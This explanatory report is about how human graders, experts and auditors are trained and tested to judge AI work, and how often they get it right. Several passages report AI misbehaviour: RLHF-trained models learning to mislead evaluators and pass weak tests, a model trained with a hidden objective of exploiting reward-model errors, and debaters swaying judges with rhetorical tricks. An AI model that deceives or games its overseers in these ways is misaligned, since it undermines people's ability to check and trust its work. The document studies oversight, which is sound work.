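Newer fakes were not always harder to spot. Before any training, people were much better at spotting fakes from the 2024 generator than from the 2020 one. But *DF26* (2026) reports that viewers called real clips fake almost as often (24.0% of the time) as clips from one new video generator (25.2%). Either those generated clips had no visible flaws, or the viewers didn't know where to look, and examples could help only in the second case.

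### Systems trained on human approval

In the tax example, the newer system left out deadlines no more often than the older one. Training a model on raters' approval could make matters worse. If raters reject memos with wrong figures but pass those with missing deadlines, the training discourages only the wrong figures. The model may even learn to make its remaining errors harder to see.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how RLHF affects evaluators' accuracy. They used two small, old models. One answered questions about long passages, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote Python programs. Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each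 program and could run it on their own tests. All the evaluators practised on warm-up examples first and earned more for correct verdicts. They judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

The researchers trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of answers to questions of this kind, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this reward because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a couple of simple tests.

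| | Answers, task-specific reward | Answers, Chatbot Arena reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in outputs approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' accuracy before | 57.1% | 59.2% | 68.7% |
| Evaluators' accuracy after | 41.5% | 51.8% | 54.3% |
| Wrong outputs accepted before | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs accepted after | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Training barely increased how often the models' outputs were correct. Evaluators approved more of them mainly because they accepted more wrong ones, and in one case their verdicts became less accurate than random guessing. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so a lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes.

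The programs show how a learned cue can lose its value. Evaluators often began by looking for code that would crash on an unusual input, but the trained model made fewer such mistakes. Its faulty programs typically passed all three to five of an evaluator's tests, whereas faulty programs from before the training usually failed the first. The trained model's faulty programs were also more tangled, so evaluators who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests. In one example, the evaluator caught the earlier model's faulty program, which passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, but missed the trained model's, which passed only 26.8%.

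An approval is therefore weaker evidence that a program is right after such training. Suppose half of all programs are right and evaluators approve 70% of those, both before and after the training. The measured approval rate for wrong programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, so the share of approved programs that are wrong would rise from about 30% to 41%.

How far these results apply to normal training is in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the question-answering model had seen only the beginning of each passage during training. In about 87% of cases, the beginning did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model hadn't seen the passage at all, so it could only reward arguments for sounding right. When they gave both models the full text and switched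 to a newer model, training on the Chatbot Arena reward raised the share of correct answers from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluation.

The LessWrong version of this critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team. They say many companies have to shorten texts in training, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to read it. The second point is reasonable for hurried raters, but it doesn't explain why the model itself should answer questions about a passage it has mostly not seen. The critics also found shortened problems in the programming task, but they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect there.

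The programming result is therefore the stronger of the two, although its reward only simulated human approval. The human measurements still show how readily people accept wrong answers with good arguments, but they are weaker evidence of how often normal training produces such answers. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some further evidence that normal training can produce them. After a model was trained on human feedback, over 80% of its responses got the top satisfaction rating, and misleading language became more common. But the study measured ratings and wording, which can change without people accepting more wrong answers.

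### How much judgement carries over

The best argument that trained judgement lasts is that standards change much more slowly than AI systems. Tax law sets the condo seller's deadline no matter which model writes the memo, and a program has to work on large inputs no matter who wrote it. An evaluator who knows why programs fail on large inputs can test for that directly, even when a model has learned to pass simple tests. An evaluator who has only learned that bad programs crash on the first try will mistake that model's bad programs for good ones. On this argument, trainers should use examples to explain why something is an error, and not just what errors tend to look like.

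This is plausible, but the studies of later models support it only indirectly. The closest thing to a retest comes from the frequent ChatGPT users who were so good at recognising AI-written articles. OpenAI released o1 while Russell and colleagues were still running their experiments, so they could test the same five people on a kind of model that none of them had encountered. The table shows the share of 30 AI articles that each person caught in four of the batches.

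| Evaluator | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-Pro | o1-Pro, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 100% | 97% | 90% |
| 2 | 97% | 80% | 90% | 87% |
| 3 | 87% | 100% | 17% | 0% |
| 4 | 90% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% |

Four of the five evaluators did well with o1-Pro, though the group became a little less confident. Evaluator 3 had relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author. Evaluator 2 relied heavily on words that AI overuses, didn't know which ones Claude overused, and wrongly called 30% of the human articles in that batch AI-written. With o1-Pro, the group paid more attention to what human writing is like. They noticed, for instance, that journalists repeat "says" while AI models use synonyms. A developer could remove that cue too, so the table is better evidence that knowing many cues helps than that knowing causes does. The evaluators also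 continued to use AI for their writing, which kept their knowledge up to date.

Forgetting seems to be a smaller problem than changes in AI systems. When Guo and colleagues retested 342 of their participants five months later, accuracy had not fallen significantly in any group. But they used the same five generators, so the result shows that people remember old flaws but doesn't show whether they can find new ones. Neither study trained people on one generation of systems and tested them on the next, which would be more informative.

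Replacing the examples regularly is the obvious precaution, and research on automatic detectors suggests that a small number of new ones can help. In Russell and colleagues' study, the commercial detector Pangram did about as well as the five experts' majority vote. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested a later version, Pangram 4, on passages that two much newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, had written in the style of mathematical papers. Pangram 4 labelled at most a quarter of these passages as wholly or partly AI-written. The study's own detectors also did worse on these models, but adding 1,150 new passages, about 1.5% of the training data, raised one detector's success rate on Claude Opus 5.5 from 43% to 59%. People may learn faster or slower than that, but Guo and colleagues' specific courses took only a few minutes and would be easy to remake.

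### Work that people can't judge alone

Someone has to supply the right verdicts for fresh examples, and even specialists are less able to do this than one might expect. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level experts to check claims in AI-written research reports, which answered questions the experts had posed in fields where they had published. The researchers hid test items among the claims, and most of these contained a planted error, such as a misattributed citation or an overstated conclusion. The experts knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests.

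The experts judged 60.8% of the test items correctly. Of the 143 items, 120 contained a planted error, so someone who rejected every claim without reading it would have scored 84%. The experts must have missed at least 33 of the planted errors, even if they also got all 23 sound claims wrong. People who know the standard can evidently still miss a breach of it in a long report, where checking one claim can take hours.

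Some researchers conclude that no amount of training will equip unaided people to judge work beyond their competence. Training requires labelled examples, which nobody can provide without reliably telling good answers from bad ones. The usual proposal is to give evaluators AI assistance. One AI system might critique another's work, or two might argue for opposing answers while a person decides which answer is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed such debates in 2018, hoping that a false claim would be harder to defend than a true one against an equally able opponent.

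In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this on people without expertise in the subject. Participants chose between two statements about a little-known technology, such as supersonic airliners or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They chose again after reading a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three short turns. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another group, where a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

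The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks. The researchers chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic, and the debate group started below the 50% that guessing would give. People who came away confused and guessed would also have improved. The two groups' final scores differ by about nine points, which could easily be chance with roughly a hundred people in each. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by their confidence, did better, at 65.3%, but letting people discuss the debate afterwards added nothing.

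Earlier results are mixed. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate helped people judge claims about COVID-19 more than a single adviser did, but it mostly helped those who already held mainstream beliefs. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checking facts became significantly more accurate (73.3%) when an AI showed them search results and selected evidence, but not when it gave its verdict and confidence or presented a debate. Evidence may help more because people can check it themselves.

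### Judging the assistant

The main objection to AI assistance is that evaluators must learn to judge the assistant, which may mislead them in the same ways as the work they are evaluating. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AI models debate who was guilty in short detective stories. In some versions, one side used a rhetorical trick such as unnecessary jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. Compared with the plain version, the 369 human judges moved an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used the trick, whether it accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. A suspect was therefore about 17 percentage points more likely to be found guilty when the accuser used a trick than when the opponent did.

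Manipulation still affected judges after a practice round with immediate feedback, so a single correction did not fully protect them. The study used only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. This probably made the effect larger than it would be with tricks chosen at random, though a debater trained to win would also keep the tricks that worked.

Supporters can answer that checking a criticism is easier than finding the fault, and *DeepFact* gives some evidence for this. Huang and colleagues had experts work alone first, then review an AI fact-checker's verdicts and evidence wherever it disagreed with them. On the test items, the experts alone were right 61% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they were right 80% of the time.

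| Before the review | Share of test items | What the experts did |
|---|---|---|
| Expert wrong, AI right | 28% | Corrected four fifths of these |
| Expert right, AI wrong | 16% | Kept the right verdict on more than four fifths |
| Both right | 45% | Stayed right |
| Both wrong | 11% | Corrected none |

Two more rounds with stronger fact-checkers raised the experts' accuracy to 90.9%. Some of that gain may come from looking at difficult claims again, since no group rechecked them without the AI. The fact-checkers had also not been trained to win the experts' approval. If they were, the experts could become worse at resisting bad advice, just as the evaluators became less accurate in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

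An assistant can also mislead people without any such incentive. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that AI critics have helped people find flaws in summaries and code but sometimes report problems that don't exist. It also cites research in which every oversight method tested, including debate, worked less well as the system under review became stronger.

An assistant also doesn't help much when it has the same blind spot as the evaluator. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that both people and AI models had more trouble spotting a missing step in an argument than a contradiction or an invented fact. The tax memo that leaves out a deadline has this kind of fault, and a grader who overlooks it may ask an AI to check the memo and be told it is fine.

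## How auditors and professional graders of AI work are trained and checked

Organisations that need a reliable judgement of a long piece of AI work still tend to pay people for it. One reason is that an AI judge can be too lenient on newer systems. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, uses human graders to judge freelance projects done by AI agents. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the center's attempt to replace them with an AI judge. Staff adjusted the judge on four older systems until it passed about 3% of their projects, as human graders had. The judge then passed 17.9% of projects by GPT-5.5 and 18.8% of those by Claude Opus 4.8, while human graders had passed only 6.3% and 8.3%.

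That comparison treats the human verdicts as correct, so it matters how the graders learned to judge and who checks them.

### Grading against an accepted example

The projects come from the Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 240 real commissions, such as animated advertisements, floor plans and 3D models of jewellery. The commissions took professionals an average of 28.9 hours each. An agent's score is the share of projects on which graders judge its work at least as good as the professional's.

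New graders watch instructional videos and read documents about the grading procedure and its pitfalls. They learn to judge work as a reasonable client would, not by their own tastes. They also learn to look for typical AI faults, such as unreadable text in an image or a house that changes shape between views.

For each project, the grader reads the client's brief and studies the professional's work before opening the AI's version. The professional's work is the example of success, flaws included, so the grader doesn't mark the AI down for leaving out a minor component that the professional also left out. The grader then decides whether a client would accept the AI's work and writes down why. Graders may stop as soon as they find a flaw that makes the work unusable. The guideline limit is 20 minutes, and graders took 11.4 minutes on average in 2025. Three people grade each project independently,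 and the majority decides.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed rubric for each project. They found that work could meet the rubric and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design, so they instead asked graders to compare the work with the example and make one overall judgement. This supports the view that examples convey part of a standard that written criteria miss. But the graders also had the brief, which described much of what the client wanted.

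The researchers revised the instructions and audited the graders until at least 85% of verdicts matched on a sample of projects. Agreement was 94.4% with the final instructions.

The graders' agreement is less impressive because almost all the work failed. The best agent in 2025 passed only 2.5% of projects, and graders who reject nearly everything will nearly always agree. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, and calculating it requires knowing how often each grader passed a project.

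| Share of projects each grader passes | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa if graders agree on 94.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 94.2% | 0.04 |
| 4% | 92.3% | 0.27 |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.41 |

Individual graders probably didn't pass much more than 5% of projects, or more projects would have won a majority. Kappa was therefore probably between zero and a little over 0.4, which is moderate agreement at best.

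Graders also compared pairs of AI deliverables, which takes more than rejecting obviously poor work. They could prefer either deliverable or judge neither better, and they agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. They chose opposite winners only 5.9% of the time, so most disagreements were about whether one deliverable was better than the other.

Besides measuring agreement, the researchers rechecked every project that graders had passed. Two of them also regraded 50 randomly chosen projects and found no mistaken rejections. With a sample of that size, the true rate of mistaken rejections could still be as high as 5.8%, more than twice the best agent's pass rate.

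### When the faults are no longer obvious

Grading went quickly in 2025 because the AI agents' mistakes were often obvious. An agent might deliver eight seconds of video when the client asked for eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues expected grading to take longer and graders to agree less as the agents improved.

The agents' best score had risen to 15.8% by July 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for the company's newest model. Anthropic's page doesn't say how often the graders agreed. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the leaderboard kept by the team that runs the grading, still quoted the original agreement rate of 94.4% beside the score of 15.8%.

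That figure is unlikely to hold at the new pass rate. If each grader passes 41% of projects, chance agreement is only about 52%. Graders with a kappa of 0.41, the most favourable figure in the table, would then agree on about 71% of projects, even if their judgement were as good as before.

The work also becomes harder. A grader can reject a project after finding one serious flaw, but to pass it has to be satisfied that there are none. The Center for AI Safety describes a bathroom redesign for which GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator. The 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed and had no surface textures. A grader could discover this only by opening the 3D file, and someone who had 20 minutes and had seen a good-looking picture might not open it.

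Such oversights now affect the score differently. Suppose graders never reject good work but miss the decisive flaw in one of every ten bad deliverables. An agent that succeeds on 35% of projects would then score about 41%. Rechecking every project that passed would catch these mistakes, but the best agent of 2025 had 6 such projects, and Claude Fable 5.2 would have about 99.

Mazeika and colleagues suggested using more experienced graders and giving them more time. *GDPval*, a benchmark by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, had both, and its results suggest that agreement would still be well below 94%. Its tasks came from 44 occupations, such as law, nursing and engineering. Professionals from the relevant occupation ranked the deliverables without being told which came from a person, and each comparison took them over an hour on average.

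Patwardhan and colleagues counted two graders as agreeing fully if they gave the same verdict, half if only one called a tie, and not at all if they chose opposite winners. On this measure, the experts agreed 71% of the time. Graders choosing at random would score 50% if they never called ties, or 56% if they called ties a third of the time. The best model in that study won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons, so the experts were mostly making close comparisons, much as graders of the Remote Labor Index now are. Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's.

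Some of the disagreement may be legitimate, since these experts also weighed style, layout and relevance, and two good lawyers can prefer different memos. The two benchmarks also measure agreement differently, so 71% is only a rough guide to what agreement on the Remote Labor Index would be today.

Hiding the source of the work also helps keep graders from examining AI work more closely than a person's. Graders on the Remote Labor Index may do this, because they know which deliverable is the AI's and have learned what AI faults look like. Patwardhan and colleagues avoided most of this problem by hiding the source, though they note that experts could sometimes have guessed it from the style. OpenAI's models, for example, often used em dashes.

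### Training graders with their own explanations

More training can help professional graders agree more often, but they may still not agree very closely. Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024) hired professional linguists for *TOFUEVAL*, a study of AI-written summaries of interviews and council meetings. The models are long out of date, but *TOFUEVAL* describes the linguists' training in unusual detail.

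The linguists were given written guidelines and a practice session whose answers a smaller group had already agreed on through discussion. They then did several pilot rounds in which two people judged each item. After every round, the researchers compared the judgements, gave each linguist feedback and clarified the guidelines. Kappa rose from 0.1 to 0.3 across the three kinds of judgement they measured this way. On whether a sentence was faithful to the source, it ended at 0.42 for the interviews and 0.34 for the council meetings.

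The study had no comparison group, so the rise could be due to the feedback, the clearer guidelines or practice. Tang and colleagues credit the explanations that linguists had to write whenever they called a sentence unfaithful. From these, the researchers could tell whether a disagreement came from the linguist's reasoning or from a gap in the guidelines. Some linguists had marked sentences as unfaithful because the summary was incomplete, although completeness was a separate question. The researchers found it harder to improve agreement on relevance, for which nobody had written explanations, and eventually merged its five-point scale into two categories.

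The researchers also used the explanations to remove false alarms from the final data. This improved the labels, but it could not recover errors that the linguists had overlooked, because they had written no explanations for those.

Their method for judging completeness comes closer to solving that problem. When linguists rated completeness from 1 to 5, their idea of what a summary should contain shifted with the summaries they had just read. The researchers instead had them first list the key points of an ideal summary, then check each AI summary against that list. A grader of tax memos who had first written down "when does the exemption run out?" would be far more likely to notice that the condo seller's memo never gives the deadline.

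### What an AI auditor has to know

An auditor's work is harder to compare with an example, because no two organisations are alike and an audit produces a report on many pieces of evidence. Formal training for auditors is developing around ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and checks that govern an organisation's use of AI. Companies can hire a certification body to audit their system and certify that it meets the standard.

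ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025), sets requirements for the certification bodies. It adds AI-specific rules to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), the British edition, explains that specific competence criteria are needed because the market is new. A certification body must determine what its auditors and technical experts need to know, ensure that they know it, and keep records of their competence. Technical experts join an audit to supply specialist knowledge that the auditors lack.

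Training courses for auditors cover procedure. They can teach auditors what to ask for more easily than when to distrust the answer. BSI teaches prospective lead auditors to plan, conduct, report and follow up an audit. AIQI's free, self-paced *ISO/IEC 42006 Course* covers the rules on competence, impartiality and how long an audit should take.

Observed audits are meant to fill that gap. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, before a certification body can approve a new auditor, a competent evaluator has to watch them conduct an audit. Trainees can take part in real audits if an experienced auditor supervises them and takes responsibility for their findings. The certification body still observes its auditors from time to time after approval.

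Suppose a trainee is auditing the maker of an AI tutor and asks how staff handle complaints. A manager shows a log in which staff have closed every complaint within two days, and the trainee records that the process works. The trainee's supervisor asks to see ten complaints that staff closed without changing anything, and three of them describe the same wrong explanation of fractions. The trainee learns from a real case that closing a complaint isn't the same as resolving it, and the supervisor can explain the mistake immediately. Few raters of AI outputs get such detailed correction.

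A supervisor can see whether the trainee asked sensible questions and drew reasonable conclusions from the answers, but neither of them knows what the audit missed. If the supervisor has never thought to check whether the test questions were also in the tutor's training data, the trainee can pass every observed audit without checking this. Like Polanyi's apprentices, the trainee risks inheriting the master's errors.

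National accreditation bodies also check the certification bodies. India's accreditation body, NABCB, provides a form for this, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), which adds the requirements of ISO/IEC 42006 to its checklist. The certification body lists its documents and fills in its own column, and NABCB's assessors complete the rest. Such a review can show that a certification body has a procedure for approving auditors, but not that the auditors it approves judge correctly.

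There is no well-known study of how often AI auditors trained in this way reach correct conclusions, and there may not be any yet because the standard is so recent. Even a good auditor of management systems could certify a company whose AI performs badly, because the certificate concerns how the company manages its AI and doesn't guarantee that each system works.

### An experiment with financial auditing

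The closest experiment is in financial auditing. Bonner and Walker (1994), in *The Effects of Instruction and Experience on the Acquisition of Auditing Knowledge*, taught beginners to use financial ratios to work out what might be wrong with a company's accounts.

In a simplified case, a company sells goods for £1,000,000 that cost it £600,000, and its customers owe it £100,000. It then invents £100,000 of sales on credit.

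| | True accounts | With invented sales |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | £1,000,000 | £1,100,000 |
| Cost of goods sold | £600,000 | £600,000 |
| Owed by customers | £100,000 | £200,000 |
| Profit margin before other costs | 40% | 45% |
| Amount owed as a share of sales | 10% | 18% |

An auditor sees only the right-hand column and last year's ratios and has to work out which error would move both ratios this way.

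Bonner and Walker varied the instruction people received before practising and the feedback they received on their answers. Some instruction gave rules for doing the analysis, and some also explained why the rules work. Some people received outcome feedback and others explanatory feedback. In the case above, outcome feedback would be "invented sales". Explanatory feedback would add that invented sales increase revenue and customers' debts, but costs stay the same because no goods leave the warehouse.

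Practice with explanatory feedback produced knowledge whatever instruction came before it, but practice with outcome feedback did so only when the earlier instruction had explained why the rules work. Learners therefore needed the reasons, but could get them either before practising or from the feedback. This may be why experiments on outcome feedback disagree so much.

This suggests that AI auditors learn more from a supervisor who explains a mistake than from one who only corrects the report. It also suggests that when no supervisor is available, auditors should be taught the reasons behind each check before they start work. A trainee who knows that a benchmark score is worthless if the model trained on the questions can learn from a later report that the score was misleading, while one who has only memorised "check the training data" may not see the connection.

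The comparison has limits. Ratio analysis is a small part of a financial audit, and an accounting error changes the ratios in ways that can be calculated. The quality of a company's complaints log has no such regular link to the safety of its AI. The experiment also tested beginners soon after a short lesson, so it doesn't show how well experienced auditors judge whole organisations.

### Planting errors to test the checkers

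The person who sets a ratio analysis exercise knows the right answer because they planted the error. Planting errors can give the same certainty when testing people who check AI systems.

In *EduPanel*, researchers tested the experts who reviewed an AI judge's scores by changing some scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The 12 experts, all with teaching experience, first scored 12 videos on ten aspects of quality, then recorded how far they agreed with each of the AI's scores. The researchers had told them that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had changed its scores.

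The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. They also noticed undeserved praise (51%) somewhat more often than undeserved criticism (40%).

Such checkers are less useful when errors are rare. About a quarter of the scores in this analysis were planted errors, so most of the experts' objections were justified. If the same experts checked 1,000 scores of which only 20 were wrong, they would catch about 9 of the 20 and object to about 98 correct ones, so only about one objection in 12 would be justified. A manager who knew only that the experts had passed a test with many planted errors might trust their objections far too much at first, and might start ignoring them after a few weeks of false alarms.

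Researchers have also built a flaw into a whole AI model and asked people to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a language model to pursue a hidden aim. The model learned about supposed errors in the reward models that developers use in training, then learned to exploit them by doing whatever a reward model with those errors would score highly. For example, it put chocolate into recipes that didn't call for it. Four teams who knew nothing about the aim then investigated the model.

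Three teams worked out what the model was doing by examining its internal workings and training data as well as questioning it. The fourth team could only question the model, and it failed. With only four teams, the result could be partly due to who was on them, but it suggests that an auditor's success depends heavily on what the company lets them see. A certification body that tests its auditors with full access to a model may overestimate what they can do for a client who only lets them question it.

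The exercise is weaker evidence of how well auditors judge in general. The participants were researchers, not graduates of an auditing course, and they knew they were looking for something. They also were not given a model without a hidden aim, so the exercise did not show how often they would have reported one that wasn't there.

### From planted flaws to natural ones

An organisation that tests auditors on planted flaws wants to know how many real ones they would find. Software engineers have a simple way of estimating this, called error seeding:

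estimated number of natural errors = natural errors found × (errors planted / planted errors found)

Suppose a supervisor plants 20 errors in a company's test records, and an auditor finds 15 of them along with 6 natural errors. If natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the auditor found about three quarters of them too, so there were about 8 and the auditor probably missed about two. If natural errors are only half as likely to be found, there were about 16 and the auditor missed about ten.

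The *EduPanel* study gives a reason to doubt the assumption. One video about cell division contained an error that nobody had planted. The narrator said that DNA is copied in the first stage of division, when it is copied before division begins. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though the AI judge spotted the mistake. If each expert had independently had a 44% chance of catching the error, as they did with planted errors, the chance of all 12 missing it would have been about one in 1,000.

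This is a single case, and the comparison isn't exact, because the experts missed this error while scoring the video itself, whereas the planted errors were in the AI's scores. The difference probably arose because the researchers, to make the test fair, had removed planted errors that people could recognise only with knowledge from outside the video. The DNA error is of that kind, and one expert remarked on lacking the knowledge to judge it. The test therefore couldn't show who would miss such errors.

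Planted errors can be unrepresentative in other ways. People who know that a test contains errors will search harder than they would in their normal work. The person planting the errors may have been trained by the same people as the auditor, and so have the same blind spots. Some planted errors may be harder to find than natural ones, if a single altered digit comes without the other signs of carelessness that usually accompany a mistake.

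A poor result on planted errors is more informative than a good one. An auditor who misses half of a set of obvious errors, even after being warned about them, is unlikely to do better on subtle ones without a warning. Finding all the planted errors shows only that the auditor can find errors of that kind.

Organisations can make the test more realistic by using real failures. They could give auditors the records of systems that later failed, as those records stood before anyone knew of the problem, mixed with the records of systems that have worked well for years. The errors would then be ones that nobody had planted for auditors to find, and organisations could use the working systems to measure how often auditors raise false alarms. The test would still leave out failures that nobody has noticed.
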